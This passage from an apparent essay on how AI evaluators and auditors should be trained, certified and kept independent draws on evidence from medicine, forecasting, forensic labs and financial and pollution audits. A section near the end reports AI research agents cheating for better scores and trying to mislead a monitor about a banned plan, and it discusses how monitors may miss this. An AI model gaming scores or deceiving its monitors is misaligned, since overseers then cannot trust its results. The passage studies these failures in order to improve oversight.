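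Keir Starmer's government, which sponsored the roadmap, left office in 2026. In November of that year, Kalkar and colleagues wrote that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators exist.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential to fill the gap. An accredited body would issue it, holders would renew it periodically, and some would specialize in a sector or region. An organization could become an IVO only if its staff held current certificates. Evaluators would also have to prove their skills in practical tests, some of them hidden in ordinary work. Kalkar and colleagues suggest modeling the certificate on the AIGP, which is an odd choice because the AIGP is open to people who have never evaluated anything and mostly tests knowledge of governance. The practical tests would therefore have to provide most of the evidence that a holder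 is competent.

### What examination scores predict

Medicine has the best evidence on whether examinations identify people who will do good work, because medical boards keep candidates' scores and other agencies record what later happens to their patients.

In 2007, Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues published a study in JAMA of 3,424 physicians who had taken Canada's national clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and then practiced in Ontario or Quebec. In the examination, candidates had short encounters with a series of actors playing patients, while physicians watched and scored them. The researchers followed the candidates for 2 to 12 years and counted complaints that the medical authorities upheld or otherwise took seriously after investigating. Physicians whose communication scores were two standard deviations lower (roughly the gap between an average candidate and one near the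 bottom) had 38% more of these complaints. The scores predicted complaints even after the researchers adjusted for written examination results.

This is impressive for a few-minute encounter with an actor. But about five in six of the physicians had no such complaint, so a low score was weak evidence about any one physician. A complaint is also only a rough sign of poor care, since patients are more likely to notice rudeness than a missed diagnosis.

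Elizabeth Wenghofer and colleagues (2009) used a more direct measure. Other physicians had reviewed the records and patient care of 208 Ontario family doctors. Doctors in the bottom quarter on the written examination had more than three times the odds of an unacceptable review, and the clinical skills examination gave a similar result. The sample was small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

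In a 2024 JAMA study, Bradley Gray and colleagues examined whether physicians' examination scores and supervisors' ratings were linked to patient deaths. The study covered nearly 7,000 recently trained hospital physicians in the United States and the older patients they treated. Patients of physicians in the top quarter on the internal medicine board examination, a multiple-choice test, were 8% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings from the end of residency showed no significant link with patient deaths.

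That should worry anyone who relies on a senior evaluator's word alone. It does not show that supervisors taught these physicians nothing, or that they can't judge trainees. Residency programs have little incentive to give low ratings to people they are about to graduate, and ratings that bunch together near the top cannot predict much. But an AI evaluation team would also be tempted to rate a well-liked junior colleague generously.

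Some evidence also weighs against adding requirements on top of an examination. Most US states came to require accountants to complete 150 credit hours of college, about a year more than a normal degree, as well as pass the same national examination. John Barrios (2022) found that the rule reduced the number of people entering the profession, but he found no sign in their later careers that those who qualified under it were better accountants. But the extra year was spent in a classroom, so the study offers little evidence about supervised practice.

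The medical studies compare people who had all completed medical school and residency. They show that examination scores can help distinguish better physicians from worse ones within that group. Nobody has tested what happens when people without that training pass a medical examination and treat patients alone, but it seems fairly obvious that they would do badly. An examination for an AI credential that anyone can take after a short course would have to do much more than the medical ones, because it would have to distinguish people with a foundation of practical experience from people who have only read about the work.

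An AI examination could test part of what the evaluator in the cyberattack case needs. A question might describe four runs that stopped early and ask which log entry would best support the engineers' explanation about slow tools. A candidate who answers correctly understands the logic of the check, and it would be worrying if a working evaluator didn't. But the hardest part is picking out the four odd runs, and the question already identifies them. In the real case, the evaluator had to notice them among hundreds of transcripts and then decide whether to mention them in the summary with the release two days away. Current AI models could very probably pass every examination in the table, so a pass is weak evidence of any skill that the models still lack.

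Examiners also need answers that will stay correct. In 1950, a surgical examiner would probably have marked the radical mastectomy as the right treatment for most breast cancers. AI auditing has fewer settled answers than surgery had then. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that cover both a model and the systems around it. Nearly two-thirds proposed or outlined a method instead of applying an existing one, and the proposals took more than 28 forms, from scorecards to simulations. The searches ended in November 2024, and practice may have settled somewhat since, but exam questions about method written today would often test whether candidates agree with the examiner.

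No published study appears to link scores on the AAIA, AAIR or AIGP to the quality of anyone's later work. The credentials are too new for a study as long as Tamblyn's, but their issuers need not wait a decade to test them. They could give the same evaluation file to high scorers, low scorers and experienced auditors who had never taken the examination, and have independent experts judge the reports without knowing who wrote them. If high scorers did no better than low scorers, lawmakers would have little reason to require the certificate.

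A live examination like the Canadian one might capture more. A candidate could question an actor playing the developer's engineer, ask for logs and then write the summary. But such examinations are expensive to run. The United States dropped its version in January 2021 and Canada ended its own that June, after the pandemic interrupted both. A version for AI overseers would also need experienced evaluators to watch and score candidates, and those are the same few people novices need as mentors.

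## The case for scored practice on known-answer cases

A hospital that hires an AI auditor needs to know how often the auditor is right, which it can't learn from a mentor's endorsement or a certificate. Supporters of scored practice would measure this by having overseers judge cases to which the examiners already know the answer. A trainee might read a developer's claim and 40 transcripts, decide whether the claim holds, and learn within minutes whether they were right. After a few hundred cases, an employer could see which faults each trainee tends to miss and use the scores to choose people for the hardest work.

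Courts have relied on weaker evidence of competence than scores on known-answer cases. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets to judge whether a particular gun fired them. For many years, judges looked at these examiners' training and experience to decide whether they could testify. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that such credentials alone do not predict accuracy well enough.

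An expert's confidence is no better a guide. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein recount how Daniel Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s, assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Feedback from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. An evaluator who has read a model's transcripts and feels certain about the model could be making the same mistake, and without a score nobody would find out.

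### When experience produces good judgment

Gary Klein had spent his career studying experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman had mostly studied people whose intuition fails. They expected to disagree, but agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

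Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used the cues to teach new nurses, so at least some of this tacit knowledge could be written down. Stock traders fail the first condition because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict it.

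Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them, and their illness then seemed to confirm his intuition. An AI evaluator's errors are less likely to produce the evidence that seems to confirm them, but an evaluator who clears a model and hears of no problems may take that as proof of good judgment, even if nobody has looked for any.

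A professional can also be skilled at only part of the job. Financial auditors may judge "hard" data such as unpaid customer bills well, and signs of fraud much less well. An AI auditor could similarly be excellent at checking release records and poor at noticing that a model is hiding its abilities. Separate scores for each task would reveal a weakness that a general reputation for good judgment would hide. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus among researchers since the 1990s that expert judgment exists but develops only under particular conditions. Known-answer cases can supply one of those conditions, feedback, but they can't supply another, which is a regular link between the signs people see and what they are trying to judge. If transcripts contain no reliable sign that a model is hiding its abilities, practice on them won't teach anyone to detect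 it.

The psychologist Anders Ericsson used the term "deliberate practice" for effortful, repeated work, with feedback, on tasks chosen to improve a particular weakness. In 1993, he and two colleagues estimated how many hours violinists at a Berlin music academy had practiced alone by the age of 18. The best students had averaged about 7,400 hours, compared with about 5,300 for good students and 3,400 for those training to be music teachers.

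Later researchers disputed how much of the difference practice explains. In 2014, Brooke Macnamara and colleagues pooled 88 studies and found that deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music and less than 1% in professions. Ericsson objected that many of these studies had counted hours without a teacher or useful feedback. In a 2019 reanalysis, he and Kyle Harwell attributed much more of the variation to practice. That same year, Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the violin study and found that the best players had practiced no more than the good ones.

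The result for professions rests on few studies, and most professionals never get prompt scores to practice with. Macnamara's team also found that practice explained more of the variation in performance in predictable activities than in unpredictable ones, which fits Kahneman and Klein's first condition. But even by Ericsson's figures, people who practice equally will not end up equally good. That weakens the claim that scored practice can turn most trainees into good evaluators, and strengthens the case for using scores to select evaluators.

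### What training did for forecasters

The best experiments on training judgment come from forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Russia testing a long-range missile by a certain date. One competing team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its forecasters to receive training or none. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compares the groups' accuracy over four years.

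They used the Brier score, which for one forecast is

$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{r}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *r* is the number of possible outcomes, *f* is the probability the forecaster gave each outcome, and *o* is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 if it happens, and 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5 every time. Chang and colleagues averaged each forecaster's score over all the days a question was open, so forecasters benefited from updating early.

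The training took less than an hour. It taught forecasters to begin with a comparison class by asking how often similar things had happened before. For example, before judging whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003, an analyst could have noted that only about 13% of countries had any. An evaluator could likewise ask how often developers' explanations for stopped runs have proved correct. The training also covered averaging independent estimates, using statistical models, updating on new evidence and recognizing common biases.

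In the first year, untrained forecasters averaged 0.42 and trained ones 0.38. On a yes-or-no question, that is like always giving the right answer a 56% chance instead of 54%. The improvement ranged from 6% to 12% over the four years. The gain is small, but the training required very few resources, and some commentators had thought the questions impossible to forecast.

Why the training worked is less clear. In the first year, some forecasters took a different course, on imagining scenarios and questioning assumptions, and improved by about the same amount. The untrained group took no course, so the gain might have come partly from spending an hour thinking about how to forecast. The analysis also left out anyone who attempted 30 or fewer questions in a year. If the training made weaker forecasters more likely to drop out, it would look more effective than it was.

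The experiment also gives only limited support to scored practice, because forecasters in both groups could see their scores and ranks. The random assignment therefore tested instruction, not scoring. Untrained forecasters who returned for another year did no better than untrained newcomers, despite having had a year of scores. People who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, but they had chosen to do so and may have been more motivated. Many questions also took months to resolve, whereas a trainee on known-answer cases could get a score the same afternoon. It is reasonable to guess that faster scores would have helped more, but these tournaments didn't test that.

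The evidence for selection is better. Each year, the project moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists this among the reasons the project beat the simple average of the crowd, along with training, teamwork and better ways of combining forecasts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported that about 70% of these forecasters stayed in the top 2% the following year. Luck alone could not produce that, though working in elite teams probably helped. According to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), the best forecasters were better at inductive reasoning, were more open-minded, and saw forecasting as a skill that needed deliberate practice.

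Some employers already use scored practice. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* reports that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned a game to train its staff to be well calibrated, so that, for example, they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure.

### Blind tests in forensic laboratories

People may do better in scored practice than in ordinary work because they know somebody is checking. A blind proficiency test avoids this by slipping a known-answer case into someone's normal workload without telling them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on samples they knew were tests.

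Hundl and colleagues work at or with the Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police and has run blind tests since 2015. To create a drunk-driving case, its quality team buys blood with a known alcohol concentration, removes the vendor's label, invents a suspect and seals the tubes in an ordinary police kit. Several police officers let the team submit requests in their names. The center aims for blind cases to make up about 5% of each section's workload, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that running the program takes at least two full-time staff.

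By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 blind cases, all satisfactorily, and had recognized only 51 as tests. They spotted some by the neat handwriting on the forms, so the quality team began writing with their nondominant hands. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. Analysts who spot a test get a gift card, and those who mistake a real case for a test pay a dollar. The program is still running, and a chart from the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) shows roughly 360 blind cases submitted in 2025.

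A perfect record depends partly on which answers count as satisfactory. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, studied 51 blind cases, most of which involved several comparisons. Examiners never matched bullets or cartridge cases from different guns, and never ruled out a true match. But they called 31% of the true matches and 74% of the true non-matches inconclusive, and the laboratory counted those answers as satisfactory. Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, so "inconclusive" was often a sensible answer. Under this rule, though, an examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would also have a perfect record, and so could an AI evaluator who always reported that the evidence was insufficient. More experienced examiners did not differ significantly from the others, although the study included only 11 examiners.

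Scores also depend on how hard the test is. Commercial tests of firearms examiners usually show error rates of 1% or less, and Scurich and Albright note that the president of a major test provider has acknowledged commercial pressure to make tests easier. In 2023, the same provider issued a test with three difficult bullets, none fired from the gun in question. About 19% of the answers on those bullets were false matches. A professional committee found that some examiners had treated a lack of disagreement between two bullets as agreement. An evaluator makes a similar error by treating a lack of evidence that a model is dangerous as evidence that it is safe.

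Kalkar and colleagues cite forensic testing as a model for AI evaluators, and want accredited outside providers to run the tests. Houston's crime lab can hide a test blood sample among hundreds of real ones, but an evaluation team that examines six models a year would probably notice an invented developer. It would be easier to plant an altered transcript among the thousands that the team reads, and remove it before anyone writes the report. Whoever altered the transcript would know what the team should find, while the right answer about a real model's capabilities is much harder to establish.

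### Two evaluators and 100 cases

Even with known answers, a single percentage can mislead. Suppose two evaluators review the same 100 cases, 20 faulty and 80 sound.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases flagged | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| Sound cases flagged | 24 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 16 of 40, or 40% | 12 of 16, or 75% |
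| d-prime | 1.37 | 1.90 |

Evaluator A has the higher hit rate but also flags many more cases, and anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything. The evaluators could differ in their threshold, which is how much suspicion they need before flagging a case, or in their discrimination, which is how well they can tell faulty cases from sound ones.

A measure called d-prime separates the two. Imagine that every case gives an evaluator some feeling of suspicion. Faulty cases arouse more suspicion on average, but the feelings vary around each average in a bell curve of the same width, and the curves overlap. The d-prime is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

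$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.842. For A, d-prime is 0.842 − (−0.524), or about 1.37. For B, it is 0.253 − (−1.645), or about 1.90. B discriminates better but has a stricter threshold. A flags anything more than about half a standard deviation above the average sound case, while B flags only what is more than about 1.6 standard deviations above it.

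If B became suspicious enough to catch 16 faulty cases, B would raise about 12 false alarms by the same calculation, half as many as A. An employer might prefer to hire B and ask for a lower threshold, since it is probably easier to change how readily someone raises an alarm than how well they spot faults.

If B's threshold couldn't be changed, A would still be the better choice whenever missing a fault did more than five times as much harm as a false alarm, because A catches four more faulty cases but raises 20 more false alarms. That could easily be true of a first screening for dangerous cyber abilities, where a false alarm might take an afternoon of rerunning tests. It is less likely if every flag delays a release. The balance also depends on how common faults are. With 20 faulty cases among 1,000, A would raise about 245 more false alarms than B to catch the same four extra faults, so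 a miss would have to be about 61 times as harmful as a false alarm. Only about 5% of A's flags would then be right, and colleagues might stop taking them seriously.

One hundred cases are also too few to be confident that B discriminates better. The gap between the two d-primes is 0.53, with a standard error of about 0.51, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Each evaluator would need to review roughly 400 such cases before the gap was about twice its standard error. If blind tests made up 5% of ordinary work, as in Houston, each evaluator would have to handle about 8,000 cases to reach that number. Blind tests are therefore better for checking a whole team than for ranking its members, and any selection by score would have to rely mostly on practice cases.

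### What a score leaves out

In the forecasting tournaments, US intelligence agencies chose the questions, and forecasters decided which ones to answer. In the third year, the training advised them to pick questions where they had an advantage. That is sensible in a tournament, but an AI evaluator who followed that advice might test a model thoroughly for familiar risks and neglect an unfamiliar one. An auditor can also judge every document correctly without ever asking whether the company has a riskier internal model. If promotion depends on scores, people will put their effort into what earns points, which may not include deciding what to investigate.

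Better cases would meet part of this objection. Designers could hide four stopped runs among 300 transcripts and score whether trainees noticed them, instead of presenting the runs and asking for an explanation. They could also leave the decisive log out of the file and release it only to trainees who asked for it. Trainees would then have to choose the question as well as answer it. But designers can plant only faults they have thought of, and a trainee gets no credit for an excellent question that is not in the answer key.

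The answer key may contain its authors' mistakes, as an examination's can. Scurich and Albright distinguish scoring against the truth from scoring against the consensus of other examiners. Scoring against a consensus rewards trainees for sharing its errors, such as surgeons' long-held faith in the radical mastectomy. Kalkar and colleagues argue that, in AI evaluation, showing that someone applies a method properly does not show that the method can support the conclusion. For example, a trainee could score well at running a standard cyber test that misses an AI's most dangerous abilities.

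Supervisors and examiners have trouble judging a trainee's choice of question too, so the difficulty of scoring it is a weak reason to do without scores. An evaluation team could also list the unplanned questions trainees raised and check a year later which turned out to matter.

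## The case for changing institutions and tools before training people

An evaluator can score well on every practice case and still soften a report if the developer decides whether to hire them again. People who favor changing institutions and tools before training overseers think conditions like this matter more than an overseer's skill. Some of them blame incentives and overseers' lack of power. Others think the job requires more attention than anyone can give, so they would redesign the tools or hand more of the checking to AI.

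### Policies that rely on a person to catch mistakes

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input. All rely on a person to catch the algorithm's mistakes, and Green concludes from the research that people can't do this reliably. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant, which has pushed up detention rates. Explaining an algorithm's reasoning can even lead people to trust it more when it is wrong.

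Green expects little from training, because studies have found automation bias even in people who had training and explicit instructions to check. He traces the problem to a mismatch that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Organizations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to notice when the machine is wrong.

He also argues that a human check gives officials an excuse for using bad systems. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the department had disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. Better checking would not fully answer this objection, because it would help an agency defend a system it should never have bought.

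Green proposes requiring agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before using it. They would have to show through experiments, first with lay volunteers and then with practitioners, that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use.

The argument is strongest for people who supervise systems in use, because Green is writing about judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. An evaluator with three weeks and access to logs is in a better position. Some of the evidence on frontline staff is also encouraging. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of their algorithm's errors, and people can do better if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. Green's proposal would also create work for evaluators and auditors, who would have to design those experiments and judge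 whether laboratory results would hold in a busy office.

### How well-meaning auditors become biased

Outside assessors usually have more time than a frontline official, but the company they assess often pays them. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that most US financial auditors who lost their independence did so without noticing. Clients' managers could hire and fire them, and many auditors later went to work for clients. Audit firms also sold clients other services, such as consulting, which brought in 66% of the major firms' revenue by 1999.

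An auditor in this position can approve a slanted account without deciding to lie. People examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. They are also more willing to approve a slanted proposal from someone else than to make one themselves, and an auditor's job is to approve or reject accounts that the client wrote. AI auditors who review a developer's own risk report are in much the same position.

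The bias can also grow from year to year. Moore and colleagues suggest that this may be how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In the first year, an auditor lets through a practice at the edge of the rules. The next year, the auditor lets through something slightly worse, because objecting would mean admitting the earlier mistake. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, and by the fourth is helping to hide it. Similarly, an evaluator who accepted the slow-tool explanation after two reruns might accept it after one rerun for the next model, and without any rerun for the one after that.

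Laboratory evidence supports the claim that people believe their own biased judgments. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party swayed people even when they had clear incentives to be objective, and that their private judgments matched their public statements. Evidence from real audits is weaker. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, conceded that there was only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors harms audits, and studies of consulting fees have had conflicting results. A critic, Nelson, wanted more data before any reform, but Bazerman and colleagues replied that doing nothing was the greater risk.

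Moore and colleagues propose that audit firms do only audits, and that the board's audit committee, not management, choose the firm. The client could not dismiss the firm for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and would then have to change firms. Nobody involved in the audit could take a job with the client. Auditors would make their own assessments instead of ratifying the client's. Disclosing a conflict of interest is a poor substitute, because advisers may give more biased advice once the recipient knows about the conflict.

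Most of these protections are missing in AI. Illinois bars financial interests between auditor and developer but still lets the developer choose the auditor. In September 2026, the White House released an accord with large AI companies that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and could benefit from stricter rules.

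### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such reforms work comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a certificate that they had to renew every two years and could lose for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and the usual fee of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) was less than it cost to take and analyze the samples.

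In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years and left the rest under the old rules.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random |
| Payment | From the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | From a central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
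| Re-checks | None that affected auditors | Unannounced, on 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Engineering colleges did the re-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The colleges also visited some plants under the old arrangement near the end, without warning the auditors, to measure false reporting there.

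Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, and most of their readings fell just below it. The colleges found that 59% of these plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, the new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and reported more violations where the plant wasn't paying them. This difference is hard to attribute to the new arrangement attracting better auditors.

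About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extreme readings in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Plants had reason to respond because the regulator punished violators. In the year before the study, it cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in the sample.

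Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but that comparison wasn't randomized. The old rule limiting auditors to three years with one plant had clearly not kept them honest, so relying on rotation alone would be risky.

More training would have done little for these auditors. They already knew how to measure pollution, but many did not report what a proper measurement would have shown. If AI evaluators write lenient reports to keep their contracts, better courses or mentors probably won't stop them. A government could copy much of the Gujarat design by having developers pay into a common fund, assigning evaluators from a list and sending second teams to repeat some of the tests.

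But the Gujarat reform worked because auditors already had the necessary skill and because re-checks gave a fairly clear answer. An engineer can take another sample from the same boiler and compare the numbers, but two competent teams of AI evaluators may disagree because one found a better way to draw out the model's abilities. If a government paid evaluators for agreeing with the second team, it would reward them for missing whatever that team missed. Re-checks could still expose invented results and skipped transcripts. They could also expose a summary that left out four odd runs, if someone on the second team could recognize the runs as odd. Random assignment also requires a supply of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, while many of the experienced AI evaluators work for a handful of organizations. Formation would have to supply enough skilled people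 for both teams.

### People who oversee AI agents

An honest overseer with a secure contract can still miss things. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, and summarizes the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". The person overseeing an agent has to follow its plan and tool use while approving one action after another. After enough routine requests, people stop reading what they approve. Long use of AI may also weaken the skills they need to step in.

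They also worry that if developers treat users' approval as a sign of success when training agents, training could favor confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. Those summaries would weaken the next round of checking even further.

Evaluators face this problem when they use an agent to read transcripts. Suppose the agent sorts 300 runs and labels the four stopped ones "tool timeouts". An evaluator who has already accepted 50 accurate summaries has little reason to open those four transcripts.

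Mitchell and colleagues want the software to make people think at the right moments. It could prompt evaluators to record their own view before showing them the agent's, or to say what evidence would change their mind. It could also group related actions for review instead of interrupting for each one. Employers would enforce breaks, divide long tasks into shifts, and rotate people between work with and without AI. They would also bar anyone who benefits from an approval from deciding whether to give it.

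Employers could plant known errors in an agent's output, much as Houston's crime lab plants test samples. A reviewer who missed one would get a break, a change of task or retraining. Software could also flag reviewers who take less and less time but approve just as much. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers might misuse the data.

Many of these measures have an advantage over training because they keep working when a person's judgment is failing. An exhausted evaluator may not notice their exhaustion, even with training, but a scheduled break comes anyway. However, the evidence for the whole package is thin. Mitchell and colleagues assembled it from research on other kinds of automation and some ideas of their own, and did not test it on people overseeing agents. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike tools designed to reduce overreliance,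 so a busy team might switch them off.

The measures also depend on what the person knows. Recording a first opinion helps only if the opinion is informed. A novice who writes "nothing unusual" before the agent reports the same thing adds no protection. Mitchell and colleagues therefore include regular practice without AI and training in the kinds of errors to expect. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* similarly calls for rules that require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override a system, rather than merely be present. Under such rules, employers would need a way to teach and test that ability.

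### Letting AI do more of the overseeing

A more radical response to human limits is to give much of the work to AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to users' mistaken beliefs). For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing training methods and building on one another's results. A separate program scored each method on test questions the agents never saw.

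For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from did not improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

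The comparison favored the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing scores, while the researchers could not, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Even so, cheap agents that can test hundreds of ideas would add a lot to a field with few experienced people. They may also be able to improve models more capable than themselves. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on an automated behavior audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

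The experiment also included oversight, which is a different task from reducing a fault. An AI monitor read the agents' code before each run, and another searched the records of 1,601 attempts afterward. That search led to 39 confirmed cases of cheating. In most, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. In eight, an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. People would have struggled to check so many attempts. But nobody knows how much cheating the monitors missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor that approved the agents' code was also the same model as the agents, so they might share blind spots.

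The experiment also dealt only with faults that existing tests can measure, and much safety research has no such test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that on such work, a person's approval doesn't show that the AI is right, and systematic errors can go unnoticed. Even correct findings could lead to the release of a dangerous model if someone combined them badly.

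Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labor in which people choose or build the tests, AI searches for methods, and people refine the results. People would still have to notice faults that no test covers and question good scores when the test may be measuring the wrong thing. They may not stay better than AI at this, since human guidance brought no measurable benefit in the experiment.

Someone must still be responsible for the conclusion. In Illinois, a lead auditor has to sign the report, whether people or AI did most of the checking. If that auditor can't tell when the AI is wrong, the signature gives the developer the kind of cover Green describes, and the auditor could be blamed for a system that others chose. To sign responsibly, the auditor would need to be able to recheck a sample of the evidence without the AI and refuse to sign if the results didn't match.

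## Whether apprenticeship and supervision improve performance

Supporters of supervised practice say auditors learn to recheck evidence without AI, and to refuse to sign when it doesn't hold up, by working beside a senior who can already do both. Medicine is the best field for testing that claim, because researchers can link patients' outcomes to the programs that trained their physicians. A residency gives trainees a place to learn, a supervisor and several years of experience. Any of these could improve performance on its own, and the evidence for each is quite different.

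### Where people train

Asch (2009), in *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors*, describes a study in which he and colleagues examined 4.9 million deliveries in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007, by 4,124 obstetricians from 107 residency programs. They counted complications in the mothers, such as tears, hemorrhages and infections, and sorted the programs into five groups by their graduates' complication rates. After adjustment for the mothers' health, the physicians' years of experience and other factors, the complication rate was 10.3% for graduates of the best fifth of programs and 13.6% for graduates of the worst fifth, a difference of about one complication in every 30 deliveries.

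Some of that gap probably comes from ranking the programs by their graduates' complication rates, since a program that happened to produce a few poor obstetricians would rank near the bottom even if it taught well. But programs whose graduates had low rates of one complication generally had low rates of the others too, so the ranking is unlikely to be mostly due to chance.

A bigger problem is that the best programs may simply attract the best trainees. Asch and his colleagues adjusted for scores on medical licensing examinations, which physicians typically take near the start of residency, and the ranking hardly changed. They had complete scores for 74% of the physicians. Asch suggests that either the scores don't capture clinical ability, or residency matters more than what trainees knew when they arrived. The study can't tell which. A program that chose conscientious people with steady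 hands would look just like one that taught well. (Examination scores can still predict which physicians do better, as other studies found, without explaining why one program's graduates do better than another's.)

Asch points out that a patient has little reason to care whether an obstetrician was talented before training or became good during it. Someone hiring an AI evaluator from a respected team could take the same attitude, but anyone hoping to copy that team's training would need to know which it was, because the team's advantage might come from its choice of recruits.

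*Returns to Physician Human Capital* (Doyle, Ewer and Wagner, 2010) describes a natural experiment in which a veterans' hospital randomly assigned nearly 30,000 patients to teams of physicians from one of two residency programs, one among the best in the country and the other ranked much lower. Both teams used the same nurses, laboratories and specialists. Patients did equally well with either team, as measured by deaths and readmissions, but the top program's patients cost about 10% less to treat, and up to 25% less if they had complicated conditions. The lower-ranked program's physicians ordered more tests and took longer to order them.

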